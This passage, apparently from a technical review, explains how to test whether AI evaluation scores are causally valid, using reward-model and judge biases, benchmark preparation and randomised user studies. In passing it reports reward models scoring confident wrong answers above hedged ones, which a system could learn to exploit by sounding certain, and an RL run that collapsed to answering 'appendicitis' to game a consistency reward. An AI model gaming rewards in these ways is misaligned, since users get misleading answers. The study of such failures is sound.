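To test the method on a case where they were fairly sure of the answer, Reber and colleagues used a sentiment classifier as if it were a reward model. The classifier was accurate, so making a film review longer should hardly change its sentiment score. They chose samples of about 9,000 reviews in which length and sentiment were increasingly correlated, from one where half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones were long to one where all the positive reviews were long and all the negative ones short.

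The naive difference grew as length and sentiment became more correlated, while RATE's estimate stayed near zero. In the last sample, all the negative reviews were short and all the positive ones were long. Adjusting for sentiment would have been impossible because there were no reviews with the same sentiment but different lengths to compare. Rewriting allows that comparison by creating long negative reviews and short positive ones.

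A similar test with ArmoRM examined helpfulness, which should raise the score. As the researchers made helpful replies more likely to be complex, the naive estimate of the effect of helpfulness rose. RATE's estimate stayed positive and changed much less.

Nobody knows the true effects for working reward models. The naive comparison gave a larger estimate of length bias than RATE did for FsfairX, a popular reward model, so earlier reports may have exaggerated that bias. Other researchers built OffsetBias to correct FsfairX's biases. By RATE's estimates, OffsetBias did not favor longer replies, but it gave lower scores to complex ones. ArmoRM had little length bias and did not penalize complexity.

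### Every edit also changes the wording

A writer can make a reply longer by adding an example, repeating the conclusion or using three words where one would do, and each version may affect the score differently. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Compared to What?* that the same is true of every edit to a text. An evaluator who wants to change one variable has to choose particular words to do it, and the model may be responding to those words. In causal inference, such an edit is called a compound treatment, and "the effect of length" has no single value unless all versions of the edit have the same effect.

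In one medical example, swapping the patient's gender in 919 exam questions led the model DeepSeek-R1 to change its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence while leaving the gender alone led it to change its answer in 14.1% of cases, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The 14.9% rate alone is therefore not good evidence of gender bias. Language models are sensitive to many such details. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that evaluation choices alone can change accuracy by up to 70%.

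Yang and colleagues therefore propose comparing each edit with a paraphrase that preserves the meaning and changes about the same share of the words. On one of their medical questions, paraphrasing 5% of the text changed 6% of a model's answers, and paraphrasing 60% changed 14%, so an edit's effect would look too small next to a much heavier paraphrase and too large next to a much lighter one.

They applied this baseline to MedPerturb, a set of 100 patient descriptions that earlier researchers had used to argue that models respond to gender and writing style. Only five of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing. All five involved adding expressive language, such as exclamations and "really", and all were on the smaller of two models. Repeated runs of the same prompt would have been too lenient a baseline. Compared with the variation between those runs, 14 of 24 combinations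 of edit, question and model showed an effect, but 12 of those didn't exceed the paraphrase baseline.

A test this strict might fail to detect any effect, so Yang and colleagues also tried an edit that should change the answer. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far above the baseline. To check that an irrelevant edit had no effect, they raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth was borderline.

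A negative result in this test doesn't show that an attribute has no effect. MedPerturb is small, and paraphrasing a medical description may change its meaning slightly, which raises the baseline. Most of the measures also ignore the direction of the change, which can hide a bias. Suppose paraphrasing a reply raises the judge's score by 4 points half of the time and lowers it by 4 the other half, while lengthening raises it by 4 in 75% of cases and lowers it by 4 in the rest. The average size of the change is 4 points for both edits, but lengthening raises the average score by 2 points and paraphrasing leaves it the same. With 400 replies, the standard error of the average change from lengthening is only about 0.17 points.

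Yang and colleagues show the value of keeping the sign of each change with a second dataset, 4,472 short biographies of professors and nurses. Changing the person's gender altered the larger model's prediction of their profession only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did. But changing a man to a woman consistently lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5. This shift was clearly distinguishable from chance, although it was too small to change most answers.

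RATE already keeps the sign of the score change, and its second rewrite removes the effects of the rewriter's general habits. But it can't remove the effects of other changes that go with the attribute. If the rewriter lengthens replies by adding examples and shortens them by cutting examples, RATE's estimate of the effect of length includes the effect of the examples. Comparing the edit with a paraphrase wouldn't separate the effects of length and examples either.

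### A length budget for summaries

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) studied length in text that models had written for an ordinary task. Four language models summarised 200 science articles from *The Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs, seeing each pair in both orders. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, and winners were on average 13 or 14 words longer than losers.

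They then required every summary to be 10% of the length of its article, give or take a tenth of that target. The models often missed the target at first, and one met it in only 7% of its first drafts. A program counted the words in each draft and gave the model the size of the error, and the model tried again, up to 100 times. After this, only four of the 800 summaries still missed the target.

With the budget in place, the longer summary won 57% of the decided comparisons, and the winner was about one word longer on average. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict fell from 0.25 to 0.16.

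The one-word gap understates how much the summaries differed in length, because it averages the winner's length minus the loser's, and cases where the shorter summary won count as negative and offset the others. If the longer summary's chance of winning didn't depend on how much longer it was, an average gap of 13.5 words, with the longer summary winning 74% of the time, would mean the two summaries differed by about 13.5/(0.74 − 0.26) = 28 words on average. After the budget, the same calculation gives 1/(0.57 − 0.43), or about 7 words.

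Editing the texts is an intervention, so it gives stronger evidence than a regression that adjusts for length. But the edit changes more than length, because a model that has to cut 28 words from a summary will usually drop a fact or two. A judge that scores only on facts would then also stop preferring that summary.

Suppose ordinary summaries contain one more fact for every 10 extra words. Judge A scores only facts, at 2 points each, and Judge B scores only length, at 0.2 points per word.

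| Comparison | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries, one 20 words longer | +4 | +4 |
| The same summaries, cut to equal length and equal numbers of facts | 0 | 0 |
| A summary with 20 words of padding, against the original | 0 | +4 |
| A summary with 20 words and two facts removed, against the original | −4 | −4 |

The first two rows correspond to what Zarei and colleagues measured. Their results show that something that varies with length has a large influence on these judges, but not whether it is the extra words or the extra facts. The researchers acknowledge that their procedure guarantees a summary's length but not its content, and they collected no human ratings. The number of redrafts a summary needed was almost unrelated to the verdicts, which makes it less likely that redrafting itself damaged the summaries. The verdicts could still reflect facts that the shorter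 drafts left out.

A third possibility is that the models that wrote longer summaries were better at summarising. The budget changes which summary in a pair is longer, so the 57% could be low for that reason too. It would be more informative to check, for each pair of models, whether the one that used to write more wins less often once both have the same budget.

### Padding and truncation

Only padding distinguishes Judge A from Judge B in the table. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges with both padding and truncation. For padding, a language model expanded 50 short answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding facts. For truncation, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers from an average of 485 words to 182, stopping at the end of a sentence, so the longer version was more complete. The padding score below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer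 answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. Judges could also call a tie.

| Judge | Padding score | Preferred the complete answer to the truncated one |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | 100% |

All five judges usually favoured the complete answer. Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro also clearly favoured padding, so they partly resemble Judge B. GPT-4o and Claude are closer to Judge A. With 50 pairs, the standard error of the padding score can be as large as 0.14, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance. The padding scores also depend on the instructions. When Soumik asked the judges to reason step by step, GPT-4o's score rose to +0.26 and Claude's to +0.06.

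A flaw in the padding test affects all of these scores. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" answer was shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted whichever answer was longer. In those pairs, preferring the longer answer means preferring the unpadded one, which may contain more information. Excluding them would have made the test cleaner.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that some newer reward models are biased against long answers. For each of a set of school mathematics problems, they had a language model write a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a wordier version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words, and the wordier versions averaged 477. A reward model without length bias should score the correct answer higher than the incorrect one equally often with either version. An older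 model did so much more often with the wordy version, while several of the newest did so less often, perhaps because their developers had filtered the training data to remove a preference for length.

These results are compatible with one another and with RATE's. The 74% win rate in the summaries comes from a naive comparison, which mixes the effect of length with the effects of everything that accompanies it. Removing the difference in length removes some of the accompanying differences too. Padding isolates the effect of extra words only to the extent that the person or model writing it can avoid changing anything else, while truncation removes words and content together. RATE's length effect lies between these, depending on what the rewriter adds when asked for a longer answer. The studies also used different judges and reward models, which can differ even in the direction of their preference,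 as Soumik's results show.

An evaluator studying length should therefore specify what kind of length they mean and test it separately from content. Kim, Oh and Lee train reward models on pairs of replies with similar content but different lengths, and on pairs with different content but similar lengths. The same pairs would make a good test for an existing judge.

### Is the judge's response a mistake?

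A judge that gives higher scores to padded answers is wrong only if padding doesn't help the reader. Padding probably doesn't help, but the effect of other attributes is less obvious. Soumik found that four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted in markdown, with headings and bullet points, to the same content in plain prose. That preference may not be a mistake, since people may find markdown easier to read.

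To find out, Soumik and a volunteer compared 30 of these pairs without knowing which answer the judges had chosen. They preferred the markdown version 57% of the time, while the same four judges preferred it 73% to 97% of the time. GPT-4o preferred it 53% of the time, close to the human rate. Testing causal validity requires this comparison because it measures the effect of the same edit on the judge and on people. However, there were only two annotators, one of whom had designed the study, and they agreed on just 53% of the pairs. People's reading preferences are also still a proxy for whether the answer solves their problem.

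The effect on the reader also matters when an answer is hedged. Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of answers to test questions. Adding it to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy at choosing that answer by 22.6% on average. When both answers were incorrect, all five models scored the confident one higher than the hedged one. A reader who receives a wrong answer is better off with a warning, so in this case the hedge lowers the score but improves the outcome. A system trained to raise such a score might learn to sound certain.

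Some edits can't affect the outcome, so there is no need to measure it. Swapping the order in which a judge sees two summaries doesn't change either summary, so it can't change which is better. Yet when Zarei and colleagues made the judges choose a winner between summaries of similar length, swapping the order reversed the verdict in 24% of pairs for the most consistent judge and 53% for the least consistent. The judges tended to favour the summary next to the article in the prompt. In Soumik's study, judges that saw two identical answers and could call a tie showed almost no preference for either position. The forced choice may explain why the results differ, since a judge that sees little difference between two summaries still has to pick one.

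### Swapping the evidence

An edit can also test whether a score changes when it should. Shao (2026), in *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence*, applied this idea to benchmarks in which a system has to answer a question using a piece of evidence. Shao kept every question and its correct label but gave it the evidence from another item, chosen at random. The test statistic is

ΔEvi = accuracy with the right evidence − accuracy with swapped evidence.

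If a system scores just as well with somebody else's evidence, its accuracy doesn't measure how well it uses evidence.

A more common check is to see how well superficial information, such as the type of question, predicts the labels. Shao built an artificial version of HotpotQA to show that this check isn't enough. Swapping the evidence made no difference, even though guessing from superficial information achieved only 64% of the full system's accuracy.

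Among real benchmarks, FEVER, which asks whether a passage supports a claim, gave the clearest positive result. Swapping the passages lowered the accuracy of four language models by between 63 and 68 percentage points. This drop doesn't show that the models reasoned well about the passages, though. After the swap, one model declined to give a verdict on at least 1,980 of 2,000 claims, which it could have done just by noticing that the passage was about something else.

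Accuracy can barely change after an edit because the system being tested is too weak to use the edited text. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Shao first tested a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Its accuracy rose by about 1 percentage point after Shao swapped the first sentence, which suggested that the sentence was irrelevant. With four stronger models, accuracy fell by 26 to 37 points. The benchmark did require the first sentence, but the simple classifier hadn't been able to use it. One of the stronger models still reached 60% accuracy from the second sentence alone, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three labels, so part of its score came from something other than comparing the sentences.

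A lopsided set of labels can also produce a result near zero. In a version of HotpotQA that Shao rebuilt from real data, 578 of 600 test items had the same label, so a system that always gave that label would be right 96% of the time. The three models Shao tested on it lost at most 0.2 points when the evidence changed. This is a reason to distrust high scores on the benchmark, but it doesn't show whether the models could use evidence on a more balanced one.

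The company could run the same test on its judge by pairing each reply with another customer's question. A reply to the wrong question will rarely solve the problem, so the score should fall sharply. If the average fell only from 75 to 73, the judge would mostly be scoring how replies are written, however well its scores correlated with success in past data. Using another question about the same product makes the test harder, because the judge can't pass it just by detecting that the reply is off topic.

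## Giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores

Editing a reply shows which of its features a judge responds to. When the proxy is a model's benchmark score, an evaluator can change the models instead. One reason scores mislead is that some models have had more practice than others at the kind of task in the benchmark, and the evaluator can address this by giving every model the same extra training before the test.

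### Practice and leaked questions

MMLU, a benchmark of general and specialist knowledge, lists four answers to each question, and the model has to pick a letter. A base model, which has been trained only to continue text, may have learned the answer and still fail to give it in that form. Suppose a model has learned the answers to 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. If it always used the format properly, it would score 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 70%. If the format instead led it to pick a letter at random on half the questions, it would score 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 47.5%. Practice with multiple-choice questions could then raise its score by 22.5 points without teaching it any new facts.

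In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) define "training on the test task" as any use of knowledge about a test's tasks during training. Some developers mix questions and answers into a base model's training text. Others choose training data partly by its effect on benchmark scores. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider this cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which left some runners better prepared for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

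A leak differs from practice with a format because the model has seen the test's own questions or answers. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measured the effect of a leak on 2,048 new programming tasks, each with four options and a private fact that determines which one is right. Singh trained two versions of each model, one on the facts for half of the tasks and the other on the facts for the remaining half. Training on a task's fact raised accuracy on those tasks by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points, and by 2.8 to 10.3 points when Singh reworded or restructured them. A leaked fact helps only with its own task, so writing new test questions protects against leaks. It doesn't protect against differences in practice, because practice with a format helps with every question in that format.

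### Older and newer models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention training on test tasks at around that time. To compare models at equal computing power, they estimated the operations used in training as 6 × parameters × tokens. Llama 2 7B, with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, comes to 8.4 × 10²² operations. They then fitted the regression

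A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε,

where A is accuracy, C is computing power, c is the level of log C below which a model only guesses, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at the same computing power. It was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned every model, or trained it further, on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Afterwards, older and newer models differed by about half a point on each benchmark, which is indistinguishable from zero. The older models gained far more from the training, and some rose from chance level by more than ten points.

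Before fine-tuning, the Qwen 1.5 models looked better than Llama 2 at the same computing power, and the Pythia models did no better than chance on MMLU. After fine-tuning, all three families followed nearly the same curve.

### Recreating the gap

Heavy fine-tuning might make any group of models look alike, so the gap's disappearance doesn't prove that practice caused the gap. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore produced a similar gap themselves in two experiments.

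One experiment used only older models and compared each with a copy fine-tuned on the test task. The copies outscored the originals by about as much as newer models outscore older ones. Each pair shared a date, architecture and original training data, so only the fine-tuning can explain the difference. Fine-tuning both the originals and the copies on the test task then removed the gap, which shows that giving every model the same preparation can cancel an advantage known to come from practice.

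The other experiment kept the models the same and changed the question format. Evaluators usually run ARC Challenge (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) without showing the model a list of possible answers. They take the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, which is called a cloze evaluation. In this format, older and newer models differed by about a point at most. When the researchers presented the same questions in MMLU's format, which lists the possible answers, newer models were more than 11 points ahead.

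| Comparison | Gap before equal fine-tuning | Gap after |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer and older models, GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with and without practice, MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with and without practice, GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer and older models, ARC as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer and older models, HellaSwag as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

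The reverse change, giving MMLU as a cloze evaluation, cut the newer models' advantage from about 7 points to less than 1. If the newer models simply knew more, they should have kept their lead in either format. Leaked answers should also have helped in both formats, at least if their benefit survives rewording, as it did in Singh's experiment. However, Singh's reworded tasks still listed the four options.

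There is no equivalent test for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model mathematics as well as the format, and newer models may have already learned mathematics from similar problems. In that case, they are better at school mathematics than older models, and equal fine-tuning removes their lead by teaching the older models the same thing. The result explains where the newer models' advantage came from, but it doesn't show that the advantage is useless to someone who needs a mathematics problem solved.

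### Setting practice to the same level

Practice mediates the effect of a model's date on its score. Evaluators usually can't measure practice because developers keep their training data secret, but they can set it by giving every model the same fine-tuning. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues interpret this as the intervention do(T = t), where T is the amount of practice.

Giving every model the same preparation works only if practice eventually stops helping and every model gets enough to reach that point. Suppose practice can add at most 20 points to a score, and newer models have already gained 15 of them and older models none. Enough fine-tuning brings the total gain to 20 for both groups, and the gap from practice disappears. If there is only enough data to add 10 points, the older models gain 10 in total and the newer ones reach the maximum of 20. The remaining 10-point gap would look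 like a difference in ability.

Something like this may have happened on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Equal fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead only from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Most of the fine-tuning questions had four options, so the models had practised answering A to D but not E to J. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 to 1.6 points, and the remaining lead was no longer statistically significant.

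Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also estimated how much of the newer models' advantage does not come from practice. The estimate was −0.4 points for MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 for GSM8K (standard error 3.2). A large remaining advantage is therefore unlikely on MMLU, but on GSM8K newer models could still be about 6 points better or worse for reasons other than practice.

### Train-before-test

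Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the method more widely, to 61 models with up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks that come with training questions. They fine-tuned each model separately for each benchmark, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models, and ranked the models on every benchmark before and after fine-tuning.

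Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ over all pairs of benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ranked two models in the same order 76% of the time on average before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Putting five worked examples in the prompt, which takes much less compute, raised the average only to 0.61.

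Much of this agreement comes from differences in model size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still disagreed about which model was better in more than a third of pairs. Among the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, τ rose from 0.25 to 0.88, but it rose only from 0.25 to 0.30 among the Yi models, which all used similar amounts of computing power. When benchmarks agree because bigger models do better on all of them, their scores share a common cause, as in Kearns's leaderboard data. Train-before-test is therefore much less helpful for choosing between models of similar size and cost than the figure of 0.76 suggests.

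Fine-tuning might also produce agreement artificially, for instance by raising the scores of models that respond well to one training recipe. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence against this. Before any fine-tuning, they measured how well each base model predicted ordinary text from 2025, which none of the models could have seen. The models' rankings on this measure agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (τ = 0.78), but less well for models already trained to follow instructions (τ = 0.51). Model size probably explains part of this agreement too, because bigger models also predict text better.

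### Preparation without a training set

Many benchmarks have no training questions. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. There are two stages:

1. The model answers the one known question many times, and the reward goes to correct answers. This teaches it the format.
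2. The model answers each test question 32 times without access to the correct answer, and the reward goes to whichever final answer is most common.

The second stage can raise accuracy because a model's most common answer is right more often than its answer on a typical single attempt. If a model gets a problem right in 40% of its attempts and spreads its mistakes over many different wrong answers, the right answer will nearly always be the most common. Training then makes the model give it more often. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, training makes the model worse.

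Wang and Heckel compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions of it that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematics. In the original papers' results, the fine-tuned versions scored 27.07 points higher than the base model on average, though differences in prompts and settings may explain part of that gap. After all the models had received the same preparation, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model outscored several of the fine-tuned versions.

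Before preparation, a Llama base model scored 0.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and its fine-tuned version scored 50.0%. After both had the same preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap shrank from about 49 points to about 6.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill was the exception and kept a consistent lead. Its developers had trained it on solutions written by a stronger model. Wang and Heckel suggest that learning from a stronger model adds reasoning ability that a model can't gain from preparation alone.

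### Format, reliability or memory?

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. But many of the fine-tuned models had been trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. We would also expect the base model to catch up after similar training if that training improves both models in the same useful way.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved every one of them at least once when given 64 attempts at each, although only 23.5% of single attempts succeeded. Short training therefore seems to draw out abilities that the model already has. Whether this counts as a real improvement depends on the outcome. A customer usually sees one reply, so a model that solves a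 problem reliably is more useful than one that solves it in a quarter of its attempts.

Longer or better-guided training can do more. In the same study, another 2,000 training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) used a little help from a teacher on problems that a model could almost never solve. This increased the share of problems the model could solve in at least one of 256 attempts more consistently than ordinary reinforcement learning did, which fits the exception for distilled models.

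Preparation may also bring out memorised answers. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 question. The model reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the questions, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Equal preparation doesn't remove differences in what models have already seen. A model that has memorised a benchmark but doesn't know its format would score badly at first and well after preparation, which would look like hidden ability.

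This worry is more serious because even meaningless rewards can raise scores. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B at random raised its MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Wu and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to memorisation. They found that only correct rewards brought steady gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. Other researchers point to details of the training algorithm or the strength of the model, and *Checking the Checkers* considers the question open.

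Memorisation probably doesn't explain all of Wang and Heckel's result. They also used the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any of its questions when given the first 60% of each. The average gap between base and fine-tuned models was small across all four of their benchmarks. But each year's AIME has only 30 questions, so it is weak evidence by itself.

### How to prepare models, and signs of failure

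An evaluator who wants to compare models this way could proceed as follows:

1. Choose training data with the same task and format as the benchmark, including details such as the number of options.
2. Search the data for the benchmark's own questions. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) found no exact duplicates in its fine-tuning data, but partial matches for about 21% of the questions in one mathematics benchmark, which still needed checking.
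3. Fine-tune every model on the same data. Try the same range of learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) for each model, and choose between them using separate validation questions.
4. Repeat with more data, to see whether the gaps between models are still shrinking.
5. Report the scores from before and after, and test on questions that played no part in the preparation.

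A drop in score after fine-tuning can mean that the training has damaged the model. Scores fell for Qwen 2 and four other models in the first study, and the researchers had to use a lower learning rate for them. They also checked that their settings didn't favour older models by giving each newer model the best of five learning rates. The estimated difference on MMLU changed only from −0.5 to 0.5 points. Zhang and colleagues dropped five benchmarks on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve.

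Reinforcement learning can fail in a more obvious way. When Wang and Heckel skipped the first stage on a benchmark with four diagnoses to choose from, the model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time. This earned the reward for consistent answers, but accuracy was 25%. Anyone who looked at the distribution of answers would notice the problem, even without knowing which answers were correct.

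The computing time depends on the method. Fine-tuning the 56 models took about 10,000 hours on H100 graphics processors, while testing them took 400. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, and ordinary fine-tuning took 32 times as long.

### Does the choice of training data decide the result?

Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets, and its MATH500 score varied by more than 16 points. With their own method, the score varied by less than 1 point when they changed the known question. This comparison favours their method, because its second stage used almost the same test questions every time. To check for overfitting, they prepared models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, where the scores were nearly as high.

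We can't infer from a 16-point variation in one model's score whether the ranking of models would change. If one dataset raises every model's score by 16 points more than another does, the ranking stays the same. The ranking can change when a dataset suits some models better than others, perhaps because it resembles their earlier training data. Evaluators should therefore prepare all the models with each of at least two datasets and check whether the ranking holds.

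### What a prepared score can predict

Giving every model the same preparation changes what a test measures. Zhang's blog post *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree* describes ordinary testing as measuring which model was already ready for a test, and train-before-test as measuring which one learns it best.

The company with the AI assistant might need the scores from before preparation or the scores from after it. Suppose model X scores 70 on technical questions before preparation and 75 after, while model Y scores 60 before and 80 after. If the company plans to use the model unchanged, X is the better choice on this evidence, regardless of how it got its practice. If the company will fine-tune the model on its own support records, it should prefer Y. Publishing only the prepared scores would mislead a company that doesn't fine-tune its models.

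Neither score measures whether customers will succeed. Zhang and colleagues argue that a ranking that holds across 24 benchmarks is likely to hold for a practitioner's own task. That is reasonable for tasks that resemble the benchmarks, most of which are multiple choice. But none of these studies recorded user outcomes. Benchmarks can rank models the same way and still fail to measure something that matters to customers, such as whether the assistant asks for a missing detail before it answers. More agreement between scores therefore can't show that a score is causally valid for the change from model X to model Y.

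### Larger and more recent models

These studies used small open models, so the sizes of the gaps shouldn't be applied to current models. The first study covered models of up to 70 billion parameters, through mid-2024. The second went up to 14 billion, and the mathematics comparisons mostly involved models with 1.5 or 7 billion. Developers now train models extensively on questions and answers, so further practice with multiple-choice questions would probably change little. Among 36 chat and instruction-following models in the first study, the gaps were already somewhat smaller, at 6.3 points on MMLU and 15.4 on GSM8K. After equal fine-tuning, they fell to 0.1 and 2.7.

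The mechanism is more likely to apply to other benchmarks, particularly those whose format is new to some of the models. On the diagnosis benchmark, preparation raised a 4-billion-parameter medical model's score from 69.4% to 86%. A similar problem could affect tests that require unfamiliar software tools, but Wang and Heckel haven't tried their method on such tests. They also note that the method doesn't suit programming tasks, because agreement between several programs is weak evidence that any of them is correct.

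Outsiders often can't fine-tune the strongest commercial models. They can still put worked examples in the prompt, or ask the same questions in two formats and check whether one model still leads in both. On MMLU, changing the format revealed the problem without any training.

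## Randomising which system people receive

Editing replies and retraining models show how a score responds to a change, but not whether the people using the system do better. Finding that out requires giving people different systems and recording what happens. Companies may hope to skip this step because their usage logs already record who used which model and the outcome.

### Why usage logs mislead

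Suppose the company offers two models, Brief and Detailed, and lets customers choose between them. Half the customers are experts, who succeed 90% of the time with either model. Beginners succeed 22% of the time with Brief and 42% of the time with Detailed. Experts choose Brief 80% of the time, and beginners choose Detailed 80% of the time.

| | Success in the logs | Success if every customer used the model |
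|---|---|---|
| Brief | 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 22% = 76% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 22% = 56% |
| Detailed | 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 42% = 52% | 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 42% = 66% |

The logs make Brief look about 25 points better, although it is 10 points worse. Customers' expertise affects both which model they use and whether they succeed. A judge that scored Brief higher would seem to agree with customers' experience, so validating the judge against these logs would hide its mistake.

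The company could adjust for expertise if it had recorded it, but many of the traits that guide people's choices are hard to record. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it and then rates its summaries more highly. In programming, the difficulty of a project can affect both which assistant a developer uses and whether the assistant's code works.

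### What random assignment does

A randomised experiment, which companies often call an A/B test, assigns each customer a model at random. Experts then make up about half of each group, and any other trait is also balanced on average, whether or not anyone recorded it. In the causal graph, this removes the arrow from customers' traits to the model they use. Those traits still affect customers' success, but they no longer favour one model.

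The difference in success between the groups therefore estimates Δ_Y, the effect of switching models on the outcome. If the judge also scores the replies in both groups, the same experiment estimates Δ_M, and the company can see whether the judge gave higher scores to the model with the higher success rate.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, named the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

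When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times higher than theirs. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do. The models also did well on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases they scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of their users got that scenario right. Anyone using exam scores as a proxy for usefulness to patients would have expected the models to help.

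The transcripts suggest why they didn't. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer. These models are now old and the participants were not really ill, so the results may not apply to patients using current models.

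### Small samples, changed populations and shared data

Random assignment prevents confounding, but a small experiment is still imprecise. With 50 customers per model, the standard error of the difference between Brief and Detailed is about 10 points, and Brief would come out ahead about 15% of the time. The company would need about 370 customers per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the true difference. An estimate from a million logged cases would have almost no random error, but it would still be wrong by about 35 points because of confounding.

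The people who take part may also differ from the people the evaluator cares about. This happened in a study of developers by the research organisation METR (2026). Developers submitted tasks from their own open-source projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each task. By late 2025, more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse.

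Among ten developers who had taken part in an earlier study, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). Among 47 new developers, the estimate was 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes the true speedup is probably larger, because the missing developers and tasks are those where AI helps most.

Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if it was randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Refusing to submit a task changes the population to which the results apply. Abandoning it after assignment is a more serious problem, because the finished tasks in the two groups are then no longer comparable.

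An A/B test also assumes that one person's assignment doesn't affect another person's outcome. *When Does Interference Matter?* (2024) shows that randomising customers in an online lodging marketplace can give a biased estimate. If a new feature helps some customers book sooner, fewer rooms are left for the others, so the feature looks better than it would if everyone had it.

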